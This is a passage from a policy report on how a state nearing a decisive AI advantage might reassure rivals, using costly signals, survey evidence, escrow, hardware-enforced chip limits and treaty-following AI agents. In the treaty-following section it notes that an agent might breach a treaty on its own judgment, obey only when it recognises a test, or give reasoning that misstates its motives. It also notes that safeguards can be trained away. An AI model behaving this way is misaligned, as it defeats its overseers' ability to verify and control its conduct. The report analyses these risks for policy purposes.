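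Quek tested the four types in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They learned that X's signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and when X would have to pay it. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

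| Signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

The change for instalment costs was small enough to be due to chance. A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover that cost by carrying out the threat. For the other types, a low cost was no better than none, perhaps because a weak signal suggests a lack of resolve.

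Even when the signal cost nothing, the average rating varied from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on the type. The wording seems to have affected the answers, so changes within each row are more informative than differences between rows. Quek also tested only threats, and participants judged an imaginary country with no prospect of becoming much more powerful. They found sunk costs persuasive, but Chinese or American officials might not accept them as evidence of restraint in AI.

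### Why costs paid regardless of conduct fail

Suppose the leader is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival will attack unless it receives a convincing signal of restraint. An attack would lower the leader's payoff by 4, so a restrained leader gains 4 by avoiding it. An aggressive leader gains the same 4, plus another 6 if it later dominates its rival.

A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 4 to avoid the attack, while an aggressive one would accept up to 10. The aggressive leader can therefore copy any sunk cost the restrained leader would accept. The table shows each leader's net gain compared with suffering an attack.

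| Signal | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader that later dominates | Aggressive leader that keeps its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Sunk cost of 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Penalty of 5, due only on betrayal | 4 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 |
| Penalty of 7, due only on betrayal | 4 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 4 |

Raising the sunk cost makes matters worse. If it is 5, only the aggressive leader would pay it, so a rival that took the expense as proof of good intentions would trust the aggressive leader. Neither leader can recover the money after paying, whatever it does next, so an aggressive leader still gains 6 by dominating.

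Instalments have the same weakness. If the leader values each year at 90% of the year before, paying 0.4 a year forever costs it 4 in total, which is the most a restrained leader would accept. An aggressive leader would pay this too. It might even pay less, because if it gained its advantage after three payments and then stopped, it would have spent only about 1.1.

A penalty due only on betrayal can change the aggressive leader's choice if it is large enough. At 5, the leader still gains 1 more by dominating than by keeping its word, but above 6 it does better to keep its word. A restrained leader never incurs the penalty, so it can accept a very large one. A reducible cost can have the same effect if the leader puts down a deposit of more than 6 and gets it back only by keeping its word.

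The rival still cannot tell which kind of leader it faces, because both kinds would accept the penalty, but it no longer needs to know. Patell and Guest found one exception, in which the leader's willingness to accept a penalty reveals its intentions. An aggressive leader may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, its rival will catch up and threaten it. If it expects to lose more than 4 that way, and the penalty is more than 10, it would rather be attacked now than accept the penalty, so only a restrained leader would accept.

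Kydd's model helps explain why ordinary concessions become less useful when power is about to shift. An exploitative state refuses to make an early concession only if it would lose something valuable by waiting to cheat. If a leading state could gain only a hundredth as much by cheating today as it could after winning the race, α is 0.01. A concession then separates trustworthy from exploitative states only if each already sees about a 0.5% chance that the other is trustworthy. If they trust each other more than that, an exploitative leading state has reason to make the concession too and wait to cheat.

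An American president would give up little by sharing a few safety tools with China, whatever the president planned to do with a decisive advantage later. To be as reassuring as Gorbachev's withdrawals, a concession would have to reduce what the United States could do with its future power.

### When the gains outgrow the penalty

The first of the two main difficulties Patell and Guest describe is the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large now may be small compared with what the leader could gain later. In the worked example, a penalty of 7 prevents betrayal if domination is worth 6, but not if it turns out to be worth 60. AI could also make the penalty less painful by making the leader richer. A deposit equal to 10% of a country's yearly output would equal only 1% if the economy grew tenfold.

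Damage to a government's reputation is the most familiar penalty for breaking a public promise. Political scientists call the penalty that voters or other governments impose on a leader an audience cost. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments would also have little leverage over a state with a decisive advantage.

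They do not think the cost would fall to zero. The United States might prefer to become richer and more inventive than its rivals and keep their goodwill, rather than rule them as a tyrant. But they think this preference alone is probably too weak to make a pledge credible.

*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) offers some evidence about how much reputation a state loses today. In a survey experiment, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up could count as a breach of an earlier commitment, to a "peaceful rise" in China's case or to military restraint in Japan's. All participants then rated how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

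| Country | Average rating without the reminder | Average rating with the reminder | Share likely to believe future commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.10 | 1.71 | Fell from 31% to 13% |
| Japan | 3.07 | 2.91 | Fell from 84% to 79% |

China therefore lost more credibility than Japan for a similar breach, and the difference in average ratings was statistically significant. If people elsewhere react the same way, rivals may judge a broken promise more harshly than allies do. Reputation would then restrain the United States less, because it has more to lose from angering its allies than from angering states that already distrust it.

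The reminder also lowered trust in the Chinese government by about 0.16 on a five-point scale, but it barely changed respondents' support for US cooperation with China on some international issues. A state may therefore lose credibility without losing much cooperation, which a leader considering betrayal would care about more.

Many participants also misunderstood or forgot what they had read. Only 45% correctly said whether the text had mentioned the commitment, and only 17% of those who had read about China's commitment did. Some said they were unsure whether the question referred to an earlier promise or to current behaviour. The results were similar when Takei excluded everyone who answered incorrectly, but this left few people who had read about China's commitment.

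Takei measured how a breach affects belief in later promises. The experiment did not test whether the prospect of losing credibility makes a promise more believable in the first place. Its participants did not decide foreign policy, or imagine a China so powerful that their opinion no longer mattered. The results suggest that breaking a promise of peace damages a state's credibility in ordinary international politics, but they cannot show that the prospect of this damage would restrain a state about to gain lasting dominance.

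### When leaders or their aims change

The other main difficulty Patell and Guest describe, which they call the type shift problem, is that a state's leaders or their aims may change before the advantage arrives. An election can replace a cautious president with an aggressive one, and the same leader may want more as more becomes possible. For example, a penalty of 7 would stop leaders who value domination at 6, but not successors who value it at 9.

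Suppose the rival would lose 4 by attacking and 40 if the leader later dominated it. If p is the chance that a restrained leader will become aggressive and break its promise, the rival loses 40p on average by waiting. It therefore waits only if p is at most 4/40, or 10%. In general, the limit is c/V<sub>B</sub>, where c is the rival's loss from attacking and V<sub>B</sub> is its loss if dominated.

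This limit can be hard to meet even if change is unlikely in any one year. If the leader's government has a 5% chance each year of turning aggressive, the chance that it does so at some point is just under 10% over two years and about 14% over three. A rival that fully trusts today's government might therefore wait if it expects the leader to gain the decisive advantage in two years, but attack if it expects this to take three.

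Regular diplomacy can help, because each meeting gives the rival more evidence about the leading state's aims. Private assurances are easy to give, but a rival can still learn something if different officials describe the same goals for years. Patell and Guest also suggest appointing military and political leaders with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty. Such a record is useful but limited evidence, because none of these people has held the kind of power the rival fears.

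### Why a rival's doubts make reassurance easier

These examples assume that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. A real rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the leader will get it, or that the leader's government would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The rival's fear depends on all three, so doubt about one can offset fear about another.

Suppose a rival will attack only if it sees more than a 10% chance of domination. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, Washington would have to convince it that the chance of aggressive American intentions was no more than 10%. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 60% chance that the United States will gain it. The chance of an American advantage is then 30%, and the rival will wait as long as it puts the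 chance of aggressive American intentions at no more than a third.

If the rival initially sees a 50% chance that Washington has aggressive intentions, Washington has to lower that estimate only to 33%, instead of to 10%. A public pledge backed by a moderate penalty might achieve this, though it would not convince a rival that was sure of American dominance.

The task is easier still if the rival expects to catch up eventually. Patell and Guest point out that restraint would then have to last only until the balance of power changed. If the rival would lose 20 instead of 40 from temporary domination, it would tolerate a 20% chance of being dominated. It could wait even if it thought the other state was as likely as not to have aggressive intentions.

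Doubt helps less if the rival can act with little loss to itself. If it could remove the danger through covert sabotage at a loss of only 1, it would act whenever it saw more than a 2.5% chance of domination. With the same 30% chance of an American advantage, it would wait only if it put the chance of aggressive intentions below about 8%. The same assurance may therefore be enough to prevent open war but not sabotage.

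### Signals that governments send by accident

An attempt to reassure a rival can also make it more afraid. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could show restraint by revising its directive on autonomous weapons, but warn that other governments might infer that the Pentagon knew about new AI capabilities. New rules for secret AI weapons programmes could have the same effect, because other governments might conclude that such weapons were close.

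Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it aggressively. The overall chance of domination is 9%, so a rival that tolerates a risk of up to 10% waits. A new American policy then lowers the rival's estimate of aggressive intentions to 40%, but also raises its estimate that an advantage is possible to 50%. The chance of domination is now 12%, and the rival attacks even though it thinks better of American intentions.

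Patell and Guest think the benefits of the rules for secret programmes would probably outweigh this danger, because such rules are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near. That seems reasonable if a rival already follows American AI closely. The danger is greater if the rival's officials doubt that AI will become that powerful, as many influential people in China seem to.

A policy aimed at one audience may also cause unintended problems with another. CSET discusses American support for "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights, civil liberties and privacy. Promoting these values makes the United States' commitment to them more believable, but it may alienate partners that do not share them. It also invites charges of hypocrisy if the country's own conduct falls short.

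Companies add to the confusion because they release models and make public promises for their own reasons. CSET points out that they may judge costs differently from governments and that their interests may conflict with their home country's. A president might promise restraint in the same month that an AI company tells investors its next model will guarantee American dominance. Chinese officials would then have to decide which statement better described American plans. If the company and the government made compatible promises, both would be easier to believe.

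Evidence that would make a government's promise more convincing may also expose private data and show a rival what to steal or destroy. The government therefore has to choose how much to reveal, to whom and through which channel. For example, it might let a small group of foreign specialists see how it tests a model without publishing the results or giving them the model.

CSET recommends that governments practise sending and interpreting signals in tabletop exercises, and discuss them directly with allies and competitors. Before announcing a change to the autonomous weapons directive, American officials could ask their Chinese counterparts how they would interpret it. The answers might be misleading, since each side has reasons to hide its fears. But as Patell and Guest note, a government that never asks might not learn that its assurances have failed until its rival is already preparing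 to attack.

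## Limiting one's own future choices

A leading state that cannot prove its good intentions can make it harder for itself and later governments to act on bad ones. Some measures would create worse consequences for breaking a promise of restraint, and others would remove the means of breaking it. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. A rival that was sure such a guarantee worked would not need to trust the current president or guess who might come next.

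Patell and Guest set out many of these options for the United States. They doubt that any one would be enough, but think several together might be. The table also includes a related proposal for AI agents that obey treaties. It is ordered roughly from steps a government could take now to those that depend on future inventions.

| Measure | What it limits | Who could undo it | What a rival could observe |
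|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing leaders with a record of restraint | The choices of current officials | The president, or the next one | Their names and public records |
| Rules for government use of AI | How agencies use and modify models | The president and agency heads | The published rules, but not whether agencies follow them |
| Oversight of secret weapons programmes | How much the Pentagon can hide from Congress | The Pentagon, or Congress if the rule is a law | The rules, but not the programmes |
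| Control over first strikes and covert action | The president's freedom to attack alone | Congress, or a president who finds a loophole | The law and public votes |
| Sovereignty principles for AI models | What a model will help its users do | The developer, or anyone who can retrain the model | The written principles |
| AI agents that obey treaties | What agents do for their government | The government, by replacing or retraining them | The treaty, and any tests the government allows |
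| Limits built into AI chips | What the chips will compute | The states that approve updates, or a state that makes other chips | Signed reports from the chips |
| Escrow | Assets held abroad | The host country, or the owner by force | The assets themselves |
| Defence-only weapons | When or where weapons can fire | The owner, by tampering with them or building others | The locks, if inspectors can examine them |
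| Automatic loss of assets | What the owner keeps after a first strike | The owner, by disabling the trigger | The trigger, if inspectors can examine it |

### Laws and rules that a government could adopt now

Appointing leaders with a record of restraint matters most for the posts that oversee Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive secrets and would probably cover new weapons designed with AI.

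The government could also publish rules for its own use of AI. These could restrict access to models without safeguards, require an audit whenever someone removes a safeguard, and set out a public process for changing the rules. An official who wanted to use AI for an attack would have to involve more people and leave more records. Patell and Guest think these rules would create only minor obstacles. A president could also secretly suspend the rules while leaving the published version unchanged.

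For some Special Access Programs, the secretary of defense can waive normal reporting and inform only a few senior members and staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees. The secretary could stop granting these waivers for AI-derived weapons. A law forbidding them would be stronger, because a later secretary could not reverse it alone. But foreign governments would know only that more members of Congress were informed, not what they had learned.

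Congress could also restrict nuclear or non-nuclear first strikes, meaning attacks designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The US Constitution requires Congress to approve a war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking first. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report such action within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. Government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes in Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

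A new law could require the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so a law with similar wording might not cover it.

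The rules for reporting covert action to Congress also have loopholes. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress, and can renew this secrecy after 180 days. The president can also skip advance notice and explain later "in a timely fashion", but Congress and the White House have disputed what that phrase means. Congress could replace the phrase with a deadline, end the renewals and require the president to notify more committees.

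These laws would do little to stop a president and Congress who both wanted to dominate a rival. They would help more if only the president were aggressive. In the previous section's example, a rival waited only if it put the chance that the leading state would turn aggressive and break its promise at 10% or less. If the laws stopped half of all attempts to break the promise, the rival could accept a 20% chance of an aggressive government. With a 5% risk of such a change each year, the rival could wait four years instead of two.

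### Building the promise into AI systems

AI developers write documents, often called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest suggest writing this promise into the documents for American models, so that the models would refuse to help overwhelm another state.

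This would give some evidence of American intentions even if the rule were easy to evade. It would not be a guarantee, because users still find ways to make models do things their developers forbid, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A rival would therefore need to know that the model had refused in a test and that nobody had changed it since.

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The states would negotiate the text together, so each would know what the other's agents were supposed to refuse. An agent might check a task as follows:

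1. It looks for ways in which the goal, or a step towards it, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible interpretations.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a body set up under the treaty.
4. It estimates the chance of a breach and compares this with the risk that the treaty allows.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another way to do the task.

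The proposal addresses the difficulty states have in making believable promises, which ordinary AI agents could make worse. A loyal agent that ignores the law might break a treaty without being told to, because it judges that its government would benefit. The other side could not tell whether officials had ordered the breach, so even a sincere government would struggle to be believed. *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier essay, similarly argues that states act only through their agents, so others will be reluctant to make a deal with a state that cannot show its agents will comply.

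Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution, but AI agents may do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI, and machines carried out requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

It is less clear whether treaty-following agents would be reliable. In one experiment, judges at a leading international law competition in 2025 gave anonymously entered AI-written arguments average to superior scores but found their legal analysis weak. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law without using it to reach their answers. An agent's written reasoning may therefore not reliably show why it acted.

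Better legal skills would not solve this. An agent may follow the treaty when it recognises a test and ignore the treaty later. A government could also show inspectors one version of an agent and deploy another, or give forbidden tasks to a department whose agents the treaty does not cover. Treaty-following agents would be most useful to a government that wants to comply but fears its own AI might not, and they are much weaker protection against a government that wants to cheat.

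### How chips could enforce an agreement

Limits built into hardware would be harder for a government to remove quietly. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a device that would surround an AI chip and check how people use the chip.

A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which would use a secret key to sign reports about the AI chip's work. Many devices could combine their reports to prove, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing its exact size or how the model worked. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its key. It could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses.

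The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. It might block a large training run unless several states approved it. To keep the rules current, the processor would require a software update every few months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. If every update needed signatures from both the United States and China, neither could change the rules on its own.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two promises that such chips might support. In a balance-of-power guarantee, the leading state agrees not to get too far ahead, for instance by capping its training runs or sharing its models. In a sovereignty guarantee, it can keep its lead but promises not to threaten other states' security. This second promise is close to what Patell and Guest mean by restraint.

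Leaders would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee because they could keep most of the benefits of AI. Laggards might reject it, since they could be too far behind to catch up by the time the leader discovered a weapon that the agreement's drafters had not foreseen. Chips are also better suited to balance-of-power guarantees. They can count computations, but as Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip used to search for software flaws cannot detect whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

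The hardware could also make a benefit harder to take back. A leader that offers its models over the internet can cut off access at any time. With flexHEGs, it could instead place a model on sealed chips that the laggard controls. The laggard could use the model privately and permanently, but could not copy it or remove its safeguards.

A state able to make advanced chips could still leave the system by producing chips without the device, but this would take time, giving others a chance to respond. A hidden flaw would be more dangerous, because a state that found one could free its own chips and then refuse to sign new updates. Its rivals' chips would stop working when the current update expired. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group of states extend the old rules, but that group might then secretly keep using them after everyone had agreed to tighten them.

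Rivals would also need to trust the factories. If inspectors tested one device in every thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But a state might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of testing it. Each side could also supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results.

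Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that adequate security could take several years to develop. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated essay, reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024 but no active flexHEG projects at the time of writing. A government that expects a sudden shift in power within a year or two therefore cannot rely on this technology.

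### Housing chips abroad as a stake

In escrow, a state leaves a deposit with a third party and loses it if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could use AI chips as the deposit. It would house them in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Returning the stake too early would stop it from deterring an attack. Suppose that domination is worth 6 to an aggressive American government, as in the previous section. The government deposits assets worth 10 and gets back 2 each year. After three years only 4 remain, which is less than domination is worth to it, so it can wait until then and gain by attacking.

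Chips avoid this problem because the United States could use them without bringing them home. If it deposited money instead, the third party could hold all of it until, say, five years after American AI reached an agreed level. The rival could use those years to catch up or negotiate a more lasting settlement.

Patell and Guest's condition that the stake must at least match the gain from domination assumes that an aggressive government would certainly lose the chips it staked. If it had a probability q of keeping them, it would lose only (1 − q) times their value on average. With a gain of 6, the smallest stake that would deter it is therefore 6/(1 − q).

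| Chance that the United States saves its chips | Smallest stake that deters an attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 75% | 24 |
| 90% | 60 |

This is a serious weakness, because the power that would let the United States dominate a rival might also let it recover the chips by force. The host could reduce the danger by being ready to destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. The United States would then have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

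The stake would also lose value as the United States built newer chips at home. The United States could offset this by keeping a fixed share of its computing power abroad, or by adding to the deposit as its economy grew. Patell and Guest also mention depositing something that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, although these seem very unlikely to stop a government that expected to dominate the world.

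A larger stake also increases the owner's risk. In Patell and Guest's model, the United States loses its deposit if the rival attacks anyway. The host might also invent a breach as an excuse to keep the chips. Sealed enclosures could help by letting the host destroy the chips but not use them or copy the models stored on them.

### Weapons that cannot attack first

Patell and Guest also discuss active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. These are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, such as a missile that can fire only after an enemy attack. The locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they restrain individuals, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the whole military that owns it.

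A rival would need to know that the locks worked, that the owner could not remove them and that most of the owner's other weapons had them too. The weapon would also have to detect an attack before unlocking. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might jam its sensors to keep it locked during a real one. In negotiations, each government would have reason to favour unlocking conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

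Limits on where a weapon can operate would be simpler than limits that depend on who started a war. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace only has to detect its own location. Aarne and Petrie suggest that AI-controlled drones might one day learn to refuse offensive missions, but call this one of their most speculative ideas. Even defining an offensive mission is difficult, since a state under attack may want to destroy launchers on enemy territory.

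Active shields could help without making a first strike impossible. Suppose that domination is worth 6 to the leader and a failed first strike is worth −4. The leader would then expect to gain from attacking only if its chance of success were above 40%. If the shields reduced that chance from 80% to 30%, they would deter it.

### Losing assets automatically after a first strike

The leader could also arrange to lose something valuable if it attacked first. For example, sensors that detected an American first strike might cut the power to important military data centres. This would work like escrow, but without a host country that the United States could threaten or invade.

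The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a diplomatic version of this idea. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to continue sanctions relief. A state accused of a breach could not keep the relief by having an ally veto new sanctions.

With an automatic trigger, governments would have to decide whether anyone could stop the process. A dominant state might seize or pressure a person with that power, but without such a person, a false alarm might destroy the assets. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the United States would have almost a 10% chance of losing them within ten years. A rival might even fake an American attack so that the data centres shut down before it launches its own attack. Few governments would accept such a trigger unless they thought war was otherwise likely.

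### Problems that the technical measures share

To trust limits on the leading state's AI systems, a rival must believe that every powerful system it knows about obeys them and that no hidden ones exist. The second claim is harder to prove. Inspectors might have to track large numbers of chips across the whole country to rule out a secret data centre, and the leading state would fear that the inspectors would learn how to copy its best models.

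AI could also make domination possible indirectly. A model that refuses to design weapons might still help scientists invent better sensors, which engineers could then use in a missile defence system. Banning all such research would give up much of the benefit of advanced AI. Aarne and Petrie think that verifying the ban in the long term would mean monitoring a country's entire research system.

AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and a model that respects sovereignty might help to build one that does not. Developers could try to make each model refuse to work on any successor that lacks this principle. But if each generation had a 95% chance of passing the principle on, the chance that it survived ten generations would be only about 60%. Making models refuse such work could also make them harder to correct, which would increase the risk of accidents.

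A rule that nobody can change may turn out to be bad, and a malicious government could use the same technology to make its own rules permanent. FlexHEGs allow updates, but if every major state must approve them, any one state can block a necessary repair. If only a majority must approve, that majority can write rules that harm the other states. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule, but an aggressive government can simply wait for a good rule to expire.

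### Do these measures concede too much?

Critics may object that a country should not give up power or sovereignty to reassure an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would be doing so to protect itself from a very damaging war. This answer is more convincing when a measure requires giving up little and the danger of attack is high.

In the previous section's example, an attack would reduce the United States' payoff by 4. If a restrained government thought an attack had a 10% chance of happening, it would gain from a measure that removed the danger, as long as the measure itself reduced its payoff by less than 0.4. Better congressional oversight might meet that condition. Locking much of the arsenal would reduce the payoff far more, so it would make sense only if war seemed much more likely. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept their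 most drastic measures today, and are not sure that it should.

A government that wants to dominate its rival would lose much more from a fully binding promise. In the same example, it would gain 10 by avoiding an attack and later dominating, but only 4 if it had to keep its promise. It would therefore accept such a promise only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 60%. Some disagreement about concessions is really about whether the United States should want to keep the option of dominating its rival.

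If a state can make binding promises, a rival might demand more of them. Patell and Guest want researchers to focus on methods that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, and would not help a rival extract wider concessions. The United States could also ask for similar limits in return, which would be easier to defend at home than an arrangement that bound only the United States. Mazarr favours mutual restraint over threats of preventive war.

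## Combining threats, protection and assurance

A government that fears an attack on its AI programme will guard its data centres and warn that it would hit back, as well as relying on promises. Karl Mueller sorts these options into three approaches in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack likely to fail, "threaten and respond" makes it harmful to the attacker, and "reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive.

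### Matching the approach to the danger

Protection includes active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity that keeps the programme running if one site fails. The owner has to pay for all this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the owner left unguarded. Mueller also counts strikes on the rival's means of attack as protection, but warns that they could start a major war.

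Protection alone deters poorly when an attacker loses almost nothing by trying. In an earlier example, delaying a rival by three years was worth 2.44 to the attacker. If a covert cyberattack could achieve this delay, and the attacker lost only 0.1 by attempting it, the attack would be worth trying whenever its chance of success was above about 4%. Few defences can keep the chance that low. If there were also a 10% chance that the victim would trace the attack and retaliate, inflicting a loss of 4, the expected loss from trying would rise to 0.5, and the attack would be worthwhile only if its chance of success was above about 20%. Better tracing therefore makes ordinary defences more useful.

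An open strike is easier to punish because the attacker cannot hide. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and that American and Chinese nuclear forces do much to deter large attacks. But threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not be enough. A state that is losing the race might willingly accept equal damage to both programmes, so the threatened punishment has to go further.

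Threats are weaker against small attacks, because nobody expects a nuclear response to a minor act of sabotage. A government can draw a red line by stating which acts would trigger retaliation. This makes the threat more believable, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go.

Mueller's framework deals with attacks, so it needs some adjustment for a rival that merely keeps racing. Guards and retaliation do not stop a government from buying more chips. To discourage this, a state has to offer its rival something better than racing or threaten the rival's AI programme itself.

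| Danger | Protection | Threat of punishment | Reassurance and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cyberattack | The main defence, especially with good tracing | Weak if the attacker expects to stay hidden | Can reduce the motive |
| Open strike | Forces the rival to plan a larger attack | The main deterrent | Matter most if the rival's leaders are desperate |
| Continued race | Little effect | Would have to target the programme, which could start a conflict | The safest way to change the rival's choice |

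The approaches can also undermine one another. A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but strengthen a possible attacker. Forces that can retaliate may look like forces for striking first. Mueller therefore favours measures that support one approach and do little harm to another, such as backup capacity and the ability to trace attacks.

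He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, because a rival's fear depends on what it believes AGI can do. He admits that Washington has limited control over this, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to promise dramatic results and are more vocal than the government.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

A threat gives a rival a choice only if the rival can avoid punishment by complying. The promise not to punish a rival that complies is called a conditional assurance. Without it, the rival would expect to be punished even after giving something up.

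Let r be the chance of punishment if the rival resists and a the chance of punishment if it complies. If punishment would cost the rival L, and compliance means giving up something worth d, the rival complies only if

(r − a)L > d.

Suppose L is 10, d is 3 and r is 80%. If the rival sees a 10% chance of punishment after complying, the left side is 7, which is more than d, so it complies. If it sees a 60% chance, the left side is 2, so it resists. If it thinks punishment is certain whether or not it complies, the left side is zero however severe the punishment, so it resists.

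In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that scholars have paid far too little attention to assurances. They cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's account of the Korean War, in which Mao Zedong concluded that the United States was aggressive when its forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea in October 1950, and then dismissed American promises of restraint. Saddam Hussein similarly had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he thought the United States would remove him whatever he did.

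The same problem could arise if the United States threatened to punish China for racing. Beijing would need to believe that if it slowed down, Washington would lift the pressure and not use its larger lead to demand something else.

### When to threaten, assure or do both

Kydd and McManus (2015) included assurances in a formal model of crisis bargaining. As Cebul and colleagues summarise it, leaders who break a public assurance face an audience cost at home. This makes attacking less attractive to the challenger, the state making demands, so it will accept a smaller share of the disputed prize. A public threat has the opposite effect, because a challenger that would be embarrassed to back down will hold out for more.

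The earlier bargaining examples show when threats, protection and assurance are each useful. In the ordinary case, war is worth 0.5 to state A, and state B would concede up to 0.7 to avoid it. If A threatens war and would lose 0.1 by backing down, A will fight if offered less than 0.6, so B has reason to offer 0.6. A needs no special assurance, because it would rather keep 0.6 than fight for 0.5.

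With a large first-strike advantage, A needed a share of at least 0.65 not to attack, and B would let it have at most 0.55. A threat widens the gap here by raising A's minimum further. An assurance can close the gap by lowering that minimum. If A would lose 0.15 by breaking a promise not to attack, its minimum falls to 0.5, and any split that gives it between 0.5 and 0.55 keeps the peace.

A needs both a threat and an assurance when B's concession would change the balance of power. Suppose the two states share a prize equally, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of it by fighting. A demands chips that would give it 0.6 of the prize but also raise its chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.8. Without a threat, B has no reason to hand over the chips. A threat alone isn't enough either, because once A has the chips, war is worth 0.7 to it, so it will want at least that much. B would then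 be left with at most 0.3, which it could get by fighting now. B therefore complies only if A threatens war over a refusal and would also lose more than 0.1 by making further demands.

| Situation | Threat | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| A would be content once it had what it demanded | Useful | Hardly needed |
| Each side is tempted to strike first | Harmful | Needed |
| B's concession would make A stronger | Needed | Needed |

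A demand that a rival halt its AI programme usually belongs in the last row, because complying puts the rival further behind. The audience cost is the weak point, since voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, as the section on peaceful intentions explained. Cebul and colleagues also doubt that audience costs are enough to make assurances credible, and look instead at a state's power and past conduct.

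### How power weakens an assurance

In the theory of Cebul and colleagues, power makes a state's threats more credible because the state can punish defiance more easily. But power also makes its assurances less credible, because the state can return with new demands after others comply. A reputation for restraint, which a state earns by keeping past agreements and leaving compliant rivals alone, can restore some of that lost credibility without weakening its threats.

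They tested this in March 2018 with a nationally representative survey of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatened to put pressure on American forces nearby if the United States refused.

The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Participants rated how likely China was to act if the United States refused and if it gave in. They also advised on how firmly to resist. The table shows the estimated effects, controlling for participants' backgrounds.

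| Change in the story | Credibility of the threat (five-point scale) | Credibility of the assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | −0.07, possibly due to chance | +0.35 | −0.25 |

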